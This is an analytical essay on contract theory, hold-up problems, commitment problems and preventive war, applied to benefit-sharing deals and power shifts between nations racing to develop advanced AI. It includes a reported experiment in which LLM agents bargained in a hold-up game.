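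According to Evans (2005), in *Simple Efficient Contracts in Complex Environments*, the results of Nöldeke and Schmidt and of Aghion and colleagues rest on two conditions. The parties must know from the start which good they will want to trade, and each side's investment must affect only its own costs or benefits. Hausch and Che (1999), in *Cooperative Investments and the Value of Contracting*, showed how much depends on the second condition. They call an investment selfish if it benefits the investor and cooperative if it benefits the investor's partner. Hoppe and Schmitz's seller makes a cooperative investment. If it has the right to deliver at 15, it collects 15 even for an ordinary unit, so it has no reason to adapt. Vercammen, in *Cooperative Investment and the Value of Contracting with Transaction Costs*, summarizes their finding: a contract has no value if the investment is purely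 cooperative and the parties cannot commit not to renegotiate. He also finds that contracts generally regain some value when information problems make dealing between the two sides costly.

Tirole's *Incomplete Contracts* (1999) gives an example closer to AI. A research unit tries to invent something worth *V* to a user, and nobody can describe the invention in advance. They agree that the researcher will later name a technique, which the user will either accept at a set price or reject and pay nothing. If they could rule out renegotiation, any price up to *V* would work. But if they can renegotiate and split the gains equally, the user never pays more than half of *V*, because it can reject a good invention as if it were useless and then buy it for *V*/2 when they renegotiate. Tirole shows that no contract, even one that brings in outsiders, gets the researcher more than half, which is what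 it would get without one.

An early sharing deal fails both of Evans's conditions, because nobody can yet describe what advanced AI will produce and much of what a trailing party contributes will benefit the leader. Evans thinks a contract might still work in such cases. In his contract, the buyer chooses the good and its price once everything is known, and the seller holds an option to trade on those terms that never expires. Because the two can bargain indefinitely, more than one outcome is stable. Both can therefore expect, and act on, terms that are generous to the seller if it invested and poor if it did not. But nothing obliges them to settle on these expectations. Evans relies on evidence that people take sunk costs into account when they bargain, and a leader might not.

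Private information can also protect an investor from hold-up. *Contract Design and Non-Cooperative Renegotiation* (Evans and Reiche, 2014) gives an example in which a buyer can spend 0.5 to make a good more valuable to itself, and only the buyer learns how valuable. If the seller set its terms after that, the buyer would gain only about 0.42 from the investment, so it would not invest. A contract signed beforehand can make the investment worthwhile by offering larger quantities. The contract holds even if the seller can propose new terms after seeing the buyer's order, because buyers who value the good highly sometimes place modest orders first, so the seller never learns enough to want different terms. It does not hold if its terms vary too steeply with the buyer's valuation.

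### Why it matters who owns the asset

Ownership can sometimes protect an investment that a contract cannot. Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart argued in 1986 that no contract covers every situation, so it matters who decides in the situations it leaves open. They defined owning an asset as having the right to make those decisions, which they called residual rights of control. An owner can use the asset without anyone's permission, which strengthens its position in any later bargain.

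Suppose Hoppe and Schmitz's seller owned the plant in which the buyer uses the unit. The seller could install an adapted unit there and keep 22 − 8 = 14, compared with 10 for an ordinary one, so it would adapt the unit without any contract. Now suppose the plant's former owner could spend 3 on a better layout that adds 5 to the plant's output. It would do so as owner but not as a hired manager, because the new owner could keep the 5 and pay nothing for it. Moving the plant to the seller therefore gains 4 and loses 2. Grossman and Hart concluded that ownership should go to the party whose investment matters more, even though this weakens the other party's incentive to invest.

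Tirole applies the same reasoning to a patent on the research unit's invention. If the user owns the patent, it gets the invention free, and the researcher does as little work as possible. If the researcher owns it, the user must buy a licence for *V*/2. Suppose the invention is worth 100 and achieving a probability *e* of success takes effort equivalent to 62.5*e*². With the patent, the researcher works until it has a 40 percent chance of success, which yields a net gain of 30. If it could keep the full 100, it would aim for 80 percent and the net gain would be 40. Giving the researcher the patent therefore recovers much of the loss, but not all of it.

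This gives a trailing party reason to prefer assets to promises. A right to a tenth of the leader's profits is worth only what the leader will pay when the time comes, but the trailing party can use a copy of the trained model, or a data centre on its own soil, even if talks fail. The theory assumes, however, that others respect ownership. A leader with a decisive strategic advantage might not, and a data centre on the leader's territory gives its foreign owner little more than a contract does.

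### What people did, and what AI agents did

Hoppe and Schmitz ran their experiment with 960 participants. Each pair played once, for euros, and when no price was binding, the buyer made a single offer that the seller could accept or reject. Without a contract, 41.5 percent of pairs invested, and with the renegotiable option 67.2 percent did, although backward induction implies that none would in either case. Investment was higher with the option even though it gives a selfish buyer no additional reason to pay 15.

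Fairness can explain why some sellers invest without a contract, since they may trust the buyer to share, but Hoppe and Schmitz argue that it cannot explain the rise to 67.2 percent. In standard models of social preferences, people care about each other's payoffs. The buyer is equally free to set the price with or without the contract, so these models predict the same rate of investment in both cases. Hoppe and Schmitz suggest instead that the contract works as a reference point, an idea Hart and Moore proposed in 2008. Once both parties have signed a contract that mentions 15, the seller feels entitled to 15 and treats an offer of 1 as an insult.

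If an insulted seller rejects an offer of 1, the seller gives up 1 and the buyer loses a gain of 21. Buying at 15 gives the buyer a sure 7, so offering 1 is better only if the seller will accept it more than one time in three.

Other experiments support this reading. Bartling and Schmidt found that people asked for lower markups when they already had a contract than when they were bargaining without one, although the two situations were strategically identical. Fehr, Hart and Zehnder, in *How Do Informal Agreements and Revision Shape Contractual Reference Points?*, found that contracts shape what people feel entitled to even when they can revise the terms later. Dufwenberg and his co-authors stress the threat of revenge. In their example, a painter agrees to paint a portrait for $5,000 and puts $2,000 worth of time into it. The portrait is worth $8,000 to the buyer, but he calls it ugly and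 offers $1,000. If the painter is angry enough to refuse, she gives up $1,000 and the buyer gives up a gain of $7,000.

AI agents showed no such resentment. In an October 2026 preprint, *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents*, Yao, Yang and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol play the same game with amounts in thousands of dollars. They wrote 96 business scenarios, such as the sale of a water treatment unit for an aquarium, and used three pairings of the models as seller and buyer. They also added a no-contract version whose instructions mention 15 as a commonly quoted price, for a total of 1,440 games. The table compares their results with those of Hoppe and Schmitz.

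| Terms | Investment by backward induction | Human pairs that invested | AI games with investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contract | No | 41.5% (22 of 53) | 0% |
| No contract, 15 mentioned as a usual price | No | – | 0% |
| Fixed price of 15 | No | 23.4% (15 of 64) | 0% |
| Renegotiable option at 15 | No | 67.2% (43 of 64) | 0% |
| Firm option at 15 | Yes | 90.9% (50 of 55) | 100% |

One Opus seller said it refused to adapt the unit under the renegotiable option because "the buyer gains more by declining the option". It was right about the buyers. When Yao and colleagues separately told buyer agents that the seller had already adapted the unit, none offered more than the scenario's equivalent of 1 for a unit worth 22.

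The instructions told each agent to maximise its side's profit, which alone might have produced this behaviour. Yao and colleagues therefore repeated the main games without that sentence, and investment did not change. They also checked whether the agents were just reciting the textbook answer that options protect investment. When they set the option price so low that the buyer would buy even an ordinary unit, which makes adapting a waste of money, all 48 sellers declined to adapt. In another test, a buyer agent made the investment and dealt with a pricing program. Both models invested only when they could name the price themselves.

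The comparison with people is limited because the human results come from a different laboratory procedure and the main results come from only two models. The 96 scenarios are variants of one game, so a rate of 0 or 100 percent shows how these models treat that game but is weak evidence about bargaining in general. Even without the profit sentence, the agents had a principal to represent, a full list of payoffs and a statement that the parties would never meet again, which was also true of the human experiment. Yao and colleagues expect that renegotiable contracts could regain a role in repeated relationships, where a buyer that offers 1 now will need a seller later.

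A promise that the other side can reopen seems to have some value between people, because they resent being cheated and expect others to resent it too. That value may disappear if both governments or companies leave the bargaining over an early sharing deal to agents that look only at payoffs. Only terms that the other side cannot reopen would then protect whoever contributes first.

### Supplying compute, money or data

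In Hoppe and Schmitz's model, the seller still has the unit when the buyer proposes a price, so the buyer loses something if the seller refuses. How much a contributor to an AI project can withhold depends on what it has already contributed.

A supplier of computing power is in a fairly good position while the leader is still training its systems, since it can stop the service or rent general-purpose chips to someone else. If another customer would pay 9 for the adapted unit in the game, the buyer would have to offer at least 9, and the seller would adapt even without a contract. A supplier that builds a site around one developer's hardware has no such customer. Once training is over, the leader may also be able to run the finished model on other machines.

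Once the leader has spent an investor's money, the investor has only its claim and any control rights that came with it, so voting rights or a veto over selling the company's assets may be worth more than a larger share of the profits. Data is the most exposed contribution, because the leader can copy it in an afternoon and the supplier cannot take it back. The leader then loses nothing if the supplier rejects an insulting offer, so even a supplier angry enough to refuse has no leverage.

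All three contributions are largely cooperative in Hausch and Che's sense, because they make the leader's AI better. A trailing party could protect itself more easily by investing in its own ability to use that AI. Suppose it has a right to buy access to the leader's systems at 5, and that spending 8 to adapt its hospitals and power grid raises the value of access from 10 to 22. It earns 9 if it invests and 5 if it does not. The leader cannot gain by renegotiating the price, provided that a court can verify whether it granted access and compel it to do so. An option to buy access is therefore more reliable than a promise of payment for past help, though it is worth nothing if no court can enforce it against the leader.

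### Holding back as a sunk investment

A power that slows its own AI programme in return for a later share also gives something up first and bargains later. Treating restraint as a sunk investment is an inference, because economists built the hold-up models for machinery, effort and skill, and neither Hoppe and Schmitz nor Yao and colleagues tested a party that holds back. But the resemblance is close. The power cannot recover the time it loses. Much of the benefit goes to the rival, which no longer has to rush, so the investment is largely cooperative. A court would also find it hard to verify how much faster the programme could have gone.

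Suppose China and the United States agree to divide the 10,000 units equally, 5,000 each, and China then slows its programme. No court can enforce the deal, and the United States asks for new terms. If the talks fail, the race resumes with China's chance of winning below its original 50 percent. The table shows the least China would accept and what it would get if the two split the surplus equally (computed with the same logarithmic utility and rounded).

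| China's chance if the race resumes | Least China would accept (units) | China's share with an equal split of the surplus (units) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 5,000 |
| 40% | 40 | 4,890 |
| 30% | 16 | 4,690 |
| 10% | 2.5 | 3,010 |
| 1% | 1.1 | 440 |

If the two countries bargain as equals, a moderate delay reduces China's share only slightly, and the share falls sharply only when China is far behind. If the United States can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, China gets only the value in the middle column. As the first row shows, China would then be badly off even if pausing had not lowered its chances. The danger in going first therefore depends on how far China's chances have fallen and who sets the terms.

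The inference is weakest when the party that holds back can restart quickly. If China keeps its chips running on other work, its engineers together and its latest model ready to train further, it might resume the race at 40 or 45 percent. It would then have lost little by pausing, and restarting would be a real outside option. But how quick the restart must be depends on how fast the rival is progressing. A six-month pause that might be easy to make up in an ordinary industry could be impossible to make up during an intelligence explosion.

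The ability to restart also makes the restraint worth less to the other side. A United States that expects China to be back at full speed within weeks has little reason to slow down itself, or to offer much in return for the pause. It may also resent China's preparations to restart. An experiment by Servatka and a co-author, in which people could invest in improving their own outside option, supports the idea that partners become less generous when such an investment looks opportunistic. A rival might see laboratories kept on standby as a plan to defect, even if the power keeping them ready describes this as prudence.

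Restraint differs from adapting a unit in other ways too. A power with a 1 percent chance of winning gives up almost nothing by stopping, so a leader can take little from it by bargaining afterwards. A power that fears its own AI might cause a disaster gains some safety from going slowly, and the leader cannot bargain that away. In the hold-up game, the buyer can also see what the seller did. If the United States cannot tell whether China has slowed down, it may refuse to compensate China for real restraint or compensate it for restraint that never happened. That case is closer to the problem of safety work that the partners cannot see than to hold-up.

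Hold-up also depends on the order of moves, because it arises when one side makes an irreversible sacrifice before the other has committed anything. If both powers slow down by similar amounts at the same time, neither can threaten the other with a lead it gained from the other's pause. They then bargain after the pause from roughly the same odds as before it.

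## Shifting power when no court can enforce the deal

Without a court, an early sharing deal between great powers lasts only while each prefers keeping it to fighting. Political scientists have studied this situation mostly to explain war. Fighting destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over, so some settlement would always leave both better off, yet states still fight. One main explanation is that a shift in power creates a commitment problem between a rising side and a declining one. In an AI race, the rising side is the future leader and the declining side the future trailing party.

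### Fighting before the shift

The standard model comes from Fearon's 1995 article *Rationalist Explanations for War*. Two states divide a prize worth 1 in every period, forever. A unit next period is worth δ units now, so the whole stream is worth 1/(1 − δ), or 10 when δ is 0.9. In each period the rising side proposes a division, and the declining side accepts it or fights. The winner of a fight takes the whole prize from then on, and fighting lowers the declining side's payoff by *c*. The rising side wins with probability *p*1 in the first period and with a higher probability *p*2 in any later one. Both sides know all of this, and both are risk-neutral, unlike the risk-averse powers in the running example.

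After the shift, the rising side demands as much as it can get without a fight, which is *p*2 + *c*(1 − δ) per period. That leaves the declining side with exactly what a fight would bring it by then. In the first period the rising side can be generous, but it can give away no more than that period's whole prize, which is 1. So the declining side fights at once if

(1 − *p*1)/(1 − δ) − *c* > 1 + δ[(1 − *p*2)/(1 − δ) − *c*].

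Multiplying by (1 − δ) and collecting terms gives Fearon's condition:

δ*p*2 − *p*1 > *c*(1 − δ)².

The table applies it to two sides that start with even chances, with δ at 0.9 (own arithmetic).

| Rising side's chance of winning after the shift | Declining side fights now if its cost is below |
|---|---|
| 55% | never fights |
| 57% | 1.3 |
| 58% | 2.2 |
| 60% or more | 4 |

A rise of five points is harmless, while a rise of ten leads to war unless the declining side would lose at least 4 of the 10 units at stake by fighting. The formula needs correcting at the top end. At 70 percent it gives a limit of 13, which is impossible because the rising side can never demand more than the whole prize. Even if the declining side expects nothing later, it can still get 1 for waiting, and fighting at a loss of 4 would also give it only 5 − 4 = 1. The limit therefore stays at 4 however far power shifts.

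Suppose the rising side's chance of winning will go from 50 to 60 percent and fighting costs each side 2. The declining side can fight now for an expected 5 − 2 = 3. If it waits, it gets at most 1 now and 0.2 in every later period, worth 2.8 in total. So it fights, and each side expects 3. A promise of 0.4 per period forever would have given the declining side 4 and the rising side 6. The rising side would gladly make that promise, but both sides know that once it was stronger it would demand 0.8 per period.

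Fearon stresses that the declining side attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, not because it expects to be attacked. Neither side misjudges the other, so better information would not help. The declining side also has a commitment problem. If it could bind itself to fight later rather than accept worse terms, the rising side would gain no leverage from the shift, and neither would need to fight now. Fearon's example is 1914, when German leaders feared the growth of Russian power. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans, but such a promise was so plainly unenforceable that it was not worth proposing.

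### Peace on worse terms

When the condition fails, the two sides stay at peace, but the deal does not survive. Suppose the two sides had agreed on an even split worth 5 to each, and take the harmless shift from 50 to 55 percent, again with a fighting cost of 2. In Fearon's model, the declining side gets 0.75 in the first period and 0.25 in every period after that, which is worth 3 in total. It accepts each new division because fighting would bring no more. A shift in power far too small to cause a war can therefore unravel an early sharing deal.

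The order of the payments also matters. The rising side pays the declining side well early on, before the years when it will exploit its strength. AI rivals may be unable to do this. In the running example, nearly all the wealth comes after the intelligence explosion, so a future leader has almost nothing to hand over while its rival could still fight. If nothing can be shared until after the shift, the whole prize in Fearon's example is worth 9, and even the rise from 50 to 55 percent leads to war unless fighting costs the declining side at least 4.5.

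### When every equilibrium is wasteful

In Fearon's model the rising side names all the terms, but Powell (2004), in *The Inefficient Use of Power*, found a condition that makes inefficiency unavoidable no matter who makes the offers. A side's lock-in is the amount it can secure by its own efforts, for example by fighting. If the declining side's lock-in today plus the rising side's discounted lock-in tomorrow exceeds everything there is to divide, no peaceful division can satisfy both. One of them will then depart from any efficient path, so every equilibrium is inefficient. Powell proves this for stochastic games, in which the players' situation can change from one period to the next, partly by chance.

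Suppose again that the odds start even, δ is 0.9 and fighting costs each side 1. The declining side can get 5 − 1 = 4 by fighting today. If the rising side's chance of winning goes to 80 percent, it can get 8 − 1 = 7 by fighting tomorrow, which is worth 6.3 now. The two claims add up to 10.3, but there are only 10 units to divide, so no settlement can satisfy both sides. At 70 percent the claims add up to 9.4, which leaves room for a settlement. The next table compares the two conditions (own arithmetic).

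| Cost of fighting to each side | War if the rising side names all terms and its chance passes | War under any way of bargaining if its chance passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 56.1% | 66.1% |
| 1 | 56.7% | 76.7% |
| 2 | 57.8% | 97.8% |

The columns are far apart, and for shifts that fall between them, war depends on whether the declining side will keep some power to set terms afterward. A moderate shift ruins every arrangement if the two sides would lose little by fighting, but if they would lose a lot, only a shift close to total victory, such as a decisive strategic advantage, does so.

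Powell restates the condition more simply: bargaining fails when power shifts within one period by more than the bargaining surplus. He shows that this mechanism explains quite different conflicts. In Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's model of coups, a poor majority governs, and a rich elite can seize power with little loss only in bad times such as a deep recession. The majority would like to buy the elite off with low taxes. But taxes cannot fall below zero, so one year's concession is not enough, and the elite seizes power while it can because the majority will raise taxes again when normal times return. In Rui de Figueiredo's model, a political party that rarely wins office uses rigid procedures to protect its policies from repeal by the stronger party, even though the procedures make the policies work less well. A state that expects to trail in AI could have a similar motive to insist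 on clumsy, hard-to-reverse restrictions while others still need its signature.

Acemoglu argues in *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* (2003) that the Coase theorem does not carry over to politics, because no outside body can enforce a contract against the people who control the state. The theorem holds that parties who can bargain freely and enforce their bargains will reach an efficient outcome, whoever holds the rights at the start. Citizens might offer to pay a bad ruler to adopt better policies or leave, but a ruler who takes the money can go back to the old policies, and one who steps down has no way to collect promised payments. The same problems would arise with a leader in AI. Its rivals could not rely on its promise to share, and if it gave up its advantage first, it could not rely on their promise to pay.

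Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) extends the argument to two other cases. The first is surprise attack. If war destroys 20 percent of the prize, and a side's chance of winning is more than 25 points higher when it strikes first than when the other side does, no division satisfies both. A side that holds its fire gives the other the chance to strike first, which amounts to a sudden shift in power. The second case is a concession that itself makes the recipient stronger, such as a strategic mountain pass. Fearon had shown that if each small concession changes the odds only slightly, the stronger side gradually takes what it wants without war. Powell finds that war becomes possible when the odds jump, by at least 25 points if war destroys 20 percent of the prize. Sharing computing power or model weights with a rival resembles this second case, and the risk depends on whether there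 is a threshold past which a little more computing power gives a great deal more strength.

### Slow shifts, and bargaining over the shift

Powell doubted that this mechanism explains many wars between states, because the shifts in military power that economic growth produces seem too small. But Krainin argued in *Preventive War as a Result of Long Term Shifts in Power* (2017) that slow shifts can also cause war if they persist.

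Suppose δ is 0.99, so the prize is worth 100, and fighting costs each side 10. The rising side's chance of winning grows by two percentage points per period for 20 periods, from 50 to 90 percent. No single step comes near Powell's threshold. But if peace lasts for 20 periods, the rising side can then secure 90 − 10 = 80 by fighting, which is worth about 65 today. Every peaceful path therefore leaves the declining side at most 35, but it can get 40 by fighting now. Because the declining side is patient, it weighs the whole decline ahead, so even a slow shift can lead it to fight.

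This makes it puzzling that the rising side lets the shift happen. In the earlier example, where its chance rises from 50 to 60 percent and each side loses 2 units by fighting, war leaves the rising side with 3 units. If it could limit its chance to 55 percent, it would avoid the war and keep 7. Fearon recognized that a rising state might limit its own gains, and he interpreted the old European practice of "compensation" this way. A state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals gain some too, which reduced their reason to attack.

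Thomas Chadefaux's *Bargaining over Power* (2011) extended the idea by showing that when both sides are fully informed and can bargain over the sources of their power, shifts in power never lead to war. If fully informed sides do go to war over such a shift, this bargaining must have been impossible or too burdensome. States have demilitarised territory and abandoned weapons programmes to prevent such wars.

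For AI, Chadefaux's result shifts attention from how the proceeds are divided to how fast the lead grows. A cap on the largest training runs, or a shared pace of development, would address the cause of the conflict, whereas a promise of 5,000 units addresses only its result. But the rising side has to keep the cap in place in every later period. If it can quietly lift the cap and be far ahead within a month, the declining side faces the same problem as before. Rivals can count missiles and inspect a demilitarised strip of land, but they will find it much harder to measure progress in algorithms, which may account for a growing share of the power at stake.

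### What people did in the laboratory

These models are hard to test on historical data because nobody can measure how much a past government cared about the future. Tingley, in *The Dark Side of the Future* (2011), tested Fearon's model with paid volunteers from a university. In each anonymous pair, one member proposed a division of 1 point, worth a dollar. If the other rejected it, a computer drew a winner who took everything from then on, and each side paid 0.2 points. The proposer's chance of winning that draw was 30 percent in the first round and 70 percent from the second round on. After each round, the game continued with a fixed probability of 0.3 for one group of 36 people and 0.7 for another group of 36.

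This probability serves as δ. At 0.3, Fearon's condition fails and the responder should accept a first offer of 0.73 or more. At 0.7, the condition holds and the responder should reject every first offer. After some practice, responders rejected 51 percent of first offers in the short-future group and 63 percent in the long-future group. The difference is in the predicted direction but narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.08, one-tailed). When Tingley excluded offers below half, the gap widened to 45 versus 61 percent, and it was most significant for offers of 0.7 and above.

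The model clearly predicts the difference better than the levels. Responders rejected 51 percent of offers where the theory allows for peace, but much of this was because proposers offered too little. Their average offer in the later rounds was 0.63. Accepting it was worth about 0.70 to a responder who expected a hard bargain afterwards, while fighting was worth 0.80. The results from the group with the long future are stronger evidence against the model. Responders in that group accepted 37 percent of offers, although even the best conceivable first offer was worth only about 1.56 to someone who expected hard bargaining later, compared with 2.13 for fighting. Some people may have trusted the other side not to use its strength, or disliked gambling. Michael McBride and Stergios Skaperdas, working independently with a different model, also found that a longer future made costly conflict more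 common.

In the standard theory of repeated games, a long future helps cooperation because a cheater has more to lose from later punishment. Tingley finds the reverse when power shifts toward one side over time, because the more the declining side cares about the future, the more it has to lose by waiting. This is worrying for AI, where both governments may believe that the winner's advantage will last for generations. But Tingley's responders were students playing for about 20 dollars, and real leaders facing a possible war might well be more cautious.

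### The dangerous interval

The danger of preventive action comes from the gap between a party's odds of winning the AI race and its odds of winning a fight today. While nobody knows who will lead, the next shift in power is as likely to favour one side as the other, so waiting is a fair gamble. Once a leader's advantage is complete, the trailing party cannot win a fight and must accept what it is given. The danger arises between those two moments, when everyone can see who will lead and the party that will fall behind can still act to prevent it.

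Fearon's numbers can be extended to locate that interval. Suppose the United States and China would have equal chances in a fight today, fighting would cost China 2 of the 10 units, and whoever leads in AI next period will take everything. If China thinks the United States will lead with probability *q*, waiting gives it at most 1 + 9(1 − *q*), and fighting gives it 3. Waiting is worth up to 5.5 when *q* is 50 percent, but China prefers to fight once *q* passes about 78 percent. Even when the American lead looks certain, China prefers to fight as long as the United States would win today with a probability below 70 percent. Above 70 percent, it gives in. If the two sides have equal chances today and fighting costs China 4 units or more, the interval never opens.

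*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to the race for superintelligence without a formal model. Its author thinks that a country which develops superintelligence alone is more than 50 percent likely to gain a decisive strategic advantage. Its rivals' sovereignty would then depend on its goodwill, which gives them a self-interested reason to attack first. The author adds that superintelligence itself is not the problem, because if the winner could guarantee to share the abundance, its rivals would much prefer that to risking a nuclear war.

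In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect states to sabotage any rival's attempt to seize dominance through AI, by means ranging from covert cyberattacks to physical strikes on data centres. They call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence, and hope it will discourage such attempts. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), by contrast, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that the usual reason for racing towards superintelligence, the belief that it would give its owner a decisive advantage, also gives rivals a reason to strike before the race is over. They conclude that racing invites conflict and that the great powers would do better to cooperate on avoiding the race.

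China could plausibly resort to sabotage even when war would not be worthwhile, because sabotage takes fewer resources. Suppose China could use 0.1 units per period to disrupt American projects just enough to keep the even split in place. It would keep 0.4 units per period, worth 4 in total, compared with 3 from fighting and at most 1 from waiting. But the sabotage would have to keep succeeding indefinitely against a target that learns from each attack.

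Powell describes a related worry, that the cost of deterring a rival indefinitely becomes a reason to go to war. President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state in 1953 that the unending expense of deterring the Soviet Union might "drive us to war", or into some form of dictatorship. He considered whether, in that case, the United States should attack at the best moment it could choose. The United States did not attack, although its leaders could see that its large nuclear lead was shrinking.

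### Reasons to doubt that anyone would strike

The Eisenhower episode supports those who think a preventive attack unlikely. Fearon's model explains preventive war, but he did not think the preventive motive alone had caused the First World War. He thought it made Berlin more willing to run a risk that other problems had created, and he cites Jack Levy's judgement that preventive motives are rarely enough to start a war. Powell's remark about growth also supports this view. Advanced AI might shift power much faster than steel output or population ever did, which weakens the comparison. But that is a forecast about a technology nobody has yet seen, and past wars can't confirm it.

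A decisive advantage may also never arrive. The trailing party might catch up, steal the technology or find that its nuclear weapons still deter the leader. Suppose the even split will hold unless the leader gains a decisive advantage, which happens next period with probability *r*. Keeping the deal is then worth 0.5 + 4.5(1 − *r*) to the trailing party. If its losses from fighting would be 2, it attacks once *r* exceeds 44 percent. If they would be 3, it attacks once *r* exceeds 67 percent. The LessWrong post's threshold of "more than 50 percent" lies between the two. People who disagree about preventive war between AI powers may therefore share the same logic and differ only by some twenty points in their estimates of *r*, or by one unit in the losses they expect from fighting. The losses from a full nuclear exchange would exceed the value of any share of the prize, so on these numbers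 no government would start one deliberately. The greater danger is that a government attempts limited sabotage, expecting small losses, and it leads to a larger conflict.

An attacker also has to know what to hit. Satellites can find data centres, but it is much harder to tell from outside what is running in them, and a strike on a building does not destroy copies of a model kept elsewhere or the knowledge of its engineers. This reduces what a preventive attack can achieve but doesn't necessarily make one less likely, since a government that cannot measure its rival's lead may overestimate it. More openness could make an attack more or less likely, because it would remove mistaken fears but confirm justified ones.

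Governments also contain rival factions, and in Powell's analysis this can lead a country to fight when it would otherwise settle. Suppose a ruling faction keeps 80 percent of whatever its country has and gives 20 percent to its opponents. It has a 50 percent chance of staying in power if it accepts a settlement, and 90 percent if it fights and wins. With even odds of winning, it may prefer a war that destroys as much as 19 percent of the prize, although the country as a whole would be better off settling. A government that had staked its reputation on winning the AI race might be in that position.

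The decision to attack also depends on how long the attacker expects its victim to fight back. *The Armed Peace* (Leventoğlu and Slantchev 2007) models war as a series of battles, with a chance to negotiate before each one, and finds that a large and rapid shift in power is not enough to cause war. Each side could deter a surprise attack by threatening a long war, but after the first battle both sides want peace as soon as possible, so neither believes that the other would fight long enough to make the attack unprofitable. The war that follows makes such threats more believable, because it destroys the gains that more fighting could bring. In the paper's data, 67 of the 104 wars between states from 1816 to 1991 ended before either side had won a total victory. In an AI race, a government considering sabotage would have to judge whether its victim would retaliate for months or accept an apology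 and a new division of the proceeds within a week.

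## Punishments that both sides would rather cancel

A threat to fight a long war is not believable if both sides will want peace after the first battle. Milder threats have the same weakness, including the threat to stop cooperating with whoever breaks a deal, which is usually what holds the deal together when no court can enforce it. Game theorists study this threat in repeated games, in which the same players face the same choice every period and can respond to what the others did before.

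Suppose that in each period, each of two powers either cooperates, by honouring their sharing deal, or cheats. *Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (Farrell and Maskin, 1989) gives this example of the payoffs per period.

| | Other side cooperates | Other side cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff from cooperating | 2 | −1 |
| Payoff from cheating | 3 | 0 |

In a single period, each side does better by cheating whatever the other does, so both cheat and get nothing. If the game repeats, each side can deter cheating by threatening to cheat forever once the other has cheated. Let δ again be the value today of a unit received next period. If δ is 0.9, cooperating forever is worth 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20, while cheating brings 3 at once and 0 afterwards. The threat deters cheating whenever 2/(1 − δ) is at least 3, which requires δ to be at least 1/3.

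Neither side can gain by abandoning this threat on its own. If the other side is going to cheat forever, a side that cooperates lowers its own payoff by one unit in every period. Game theorists call a plan subgame-perfect when no single player can gain by departing from it at any point, including after someone has cheated.

But the two sides can agree to cancel the punishment. After China cheats, each side gets 0 forever if they carry it out and 20 if they start cooperating again. If China expects them to start again, cheating is worth 3 + 0.9 × 20 = 21 to it, more than the 20 it gets by cooperating, so it cheats. Farrell and Maskin point out that the threat undermines itself, because players who believe they can sustain cooperation have no reason to give it up after one of them cheats once.

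The threat would work if the two sides could agree on a plan and then stop talking. In lecture notes also titled *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, Ray (2006) gives a two-round example. In round one, both players get 4 by cooperating, and either can get 5 by cheating. In round two, they can settle on an outcome worth 3 to each or one worth 1 to each. The threat of the worse outcome deters cheating, since a cheater would gain 1 in round one and lose 2 in round two. But in round two both players prefer 3 to 1 whatever happened earlier, so the threat is empty and they lose the cooperation in round one. Great powers cannot stop talking, and a diplomatic channel that helps them avoid accidents also lets a side that cheated ask the other to drop the punishment.

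### What renegotiation-proof means without a court

Bernheim and Ray (1989), in *Collective dynamic consistency in repeated games*, and Farrell and Maskin independently proposed the same minimum test. A plan specifies what each player will do after every possible course of events. It is weakly renegotiation-proof if it is subgame-perfect and the players would never all prefer to switch to what it prescribes for some other situation. Endless mutual cheating fails the test as a punishment because both players would rather start the plan over.

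The test compares a plan only with itself, so a plan in which both sides always cheat passes the test because it has no better part for them to switch to. Farrell and Maskin therefore define a strongly renegotiation-proof plan as one that never leaves both players worse off than they would be under some other weakly renegotiation-proof plan. Some games have no such plan. Bernheim and Ray relax the requirement by letting players stick to their plan if the tempting alternative is open to the same kind of objection.

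In contract theory, a court enforces the terms, so the renegotiation-proofness test applies only to them. In a repeated game, nobody enforces the deal, so the plan must give each side a reason not to cheat, and the test also covers the punishments. The even split of the 10,000 units passes as a contract, but it fails in a repeated game if its only protection is a punishment that both sides would cancel.

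Some theorists doubt that players abandon an agreed punishment so easily. De Marzo and Asheim, whose work Farrell and Maskin discuss, assume that the original agreement keeps its authority as a social norm, so either player can insist on returning to it. In Asheim's version, this can make forgiveness dangerous, because a player can pretend to forgive, cheat its partner, and then insist on the norm. The new cheating goes unpunished under the norm because both players failed to carry out the original punishment, and simultaneous failures are not punished. A law that imposes sanctions automatically until a parliament repeals it might give a punishment some of this authority.

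### A penance that the injured side wants

Another kind of punishment survives renegotiation even if neither side gives any weight to old agreements. As penance for a breach, the cheater cooperates for one period while the injured side cheats, and then both cooperate again. If the cheater refuses, it owes the same penance in the next period.

Cheating now gains 1 unit (3 instead of 2) and loses 3 units in the next period (−1 instead of 2). It does not pay if 3δ is at least 1, so δ must be at least 1/3. The cheat must also prefer doing the penance to refusing it forever, which would bring 0. The penance costs 1 and restores a stream of cooperation worth 2δ/(1 − δ), so the cheat accepts it if

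−1 + 2δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 0,

which also requires δ to be at least 1/3.

The injured side gets 3 during the penance instead of 2. With δ at 0.9, the penance is worth 21 to the injured side, and cancelling it is worth 20. The cheat would prefer to cancel, since the penance leaves it with 17, but the injured side has no reason to agree. Eric van Damme showed in *Renegotiation-proof equilibria in repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1989) that in games of this type, cooperation can survive at the same values of δ with or without renegotiation.

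The example leaves out cash payments. During the penance the two sides get a total of 2 units, compared with 4 if they cooperated, so both would gain if the cheat bought a pardon for anything between 1 and 3 units. A price of 3 hurts the cheat as much as the penance would, so it deters cheating equally well. A price of 2 deters cheating only if δ is at least 1/2. A price near 1 hardly deters anyone, because the cheat gains a unit now and gives back little more than a unit later. Rivals who can easily pay each other therefore need the injured side to insist on a high price.

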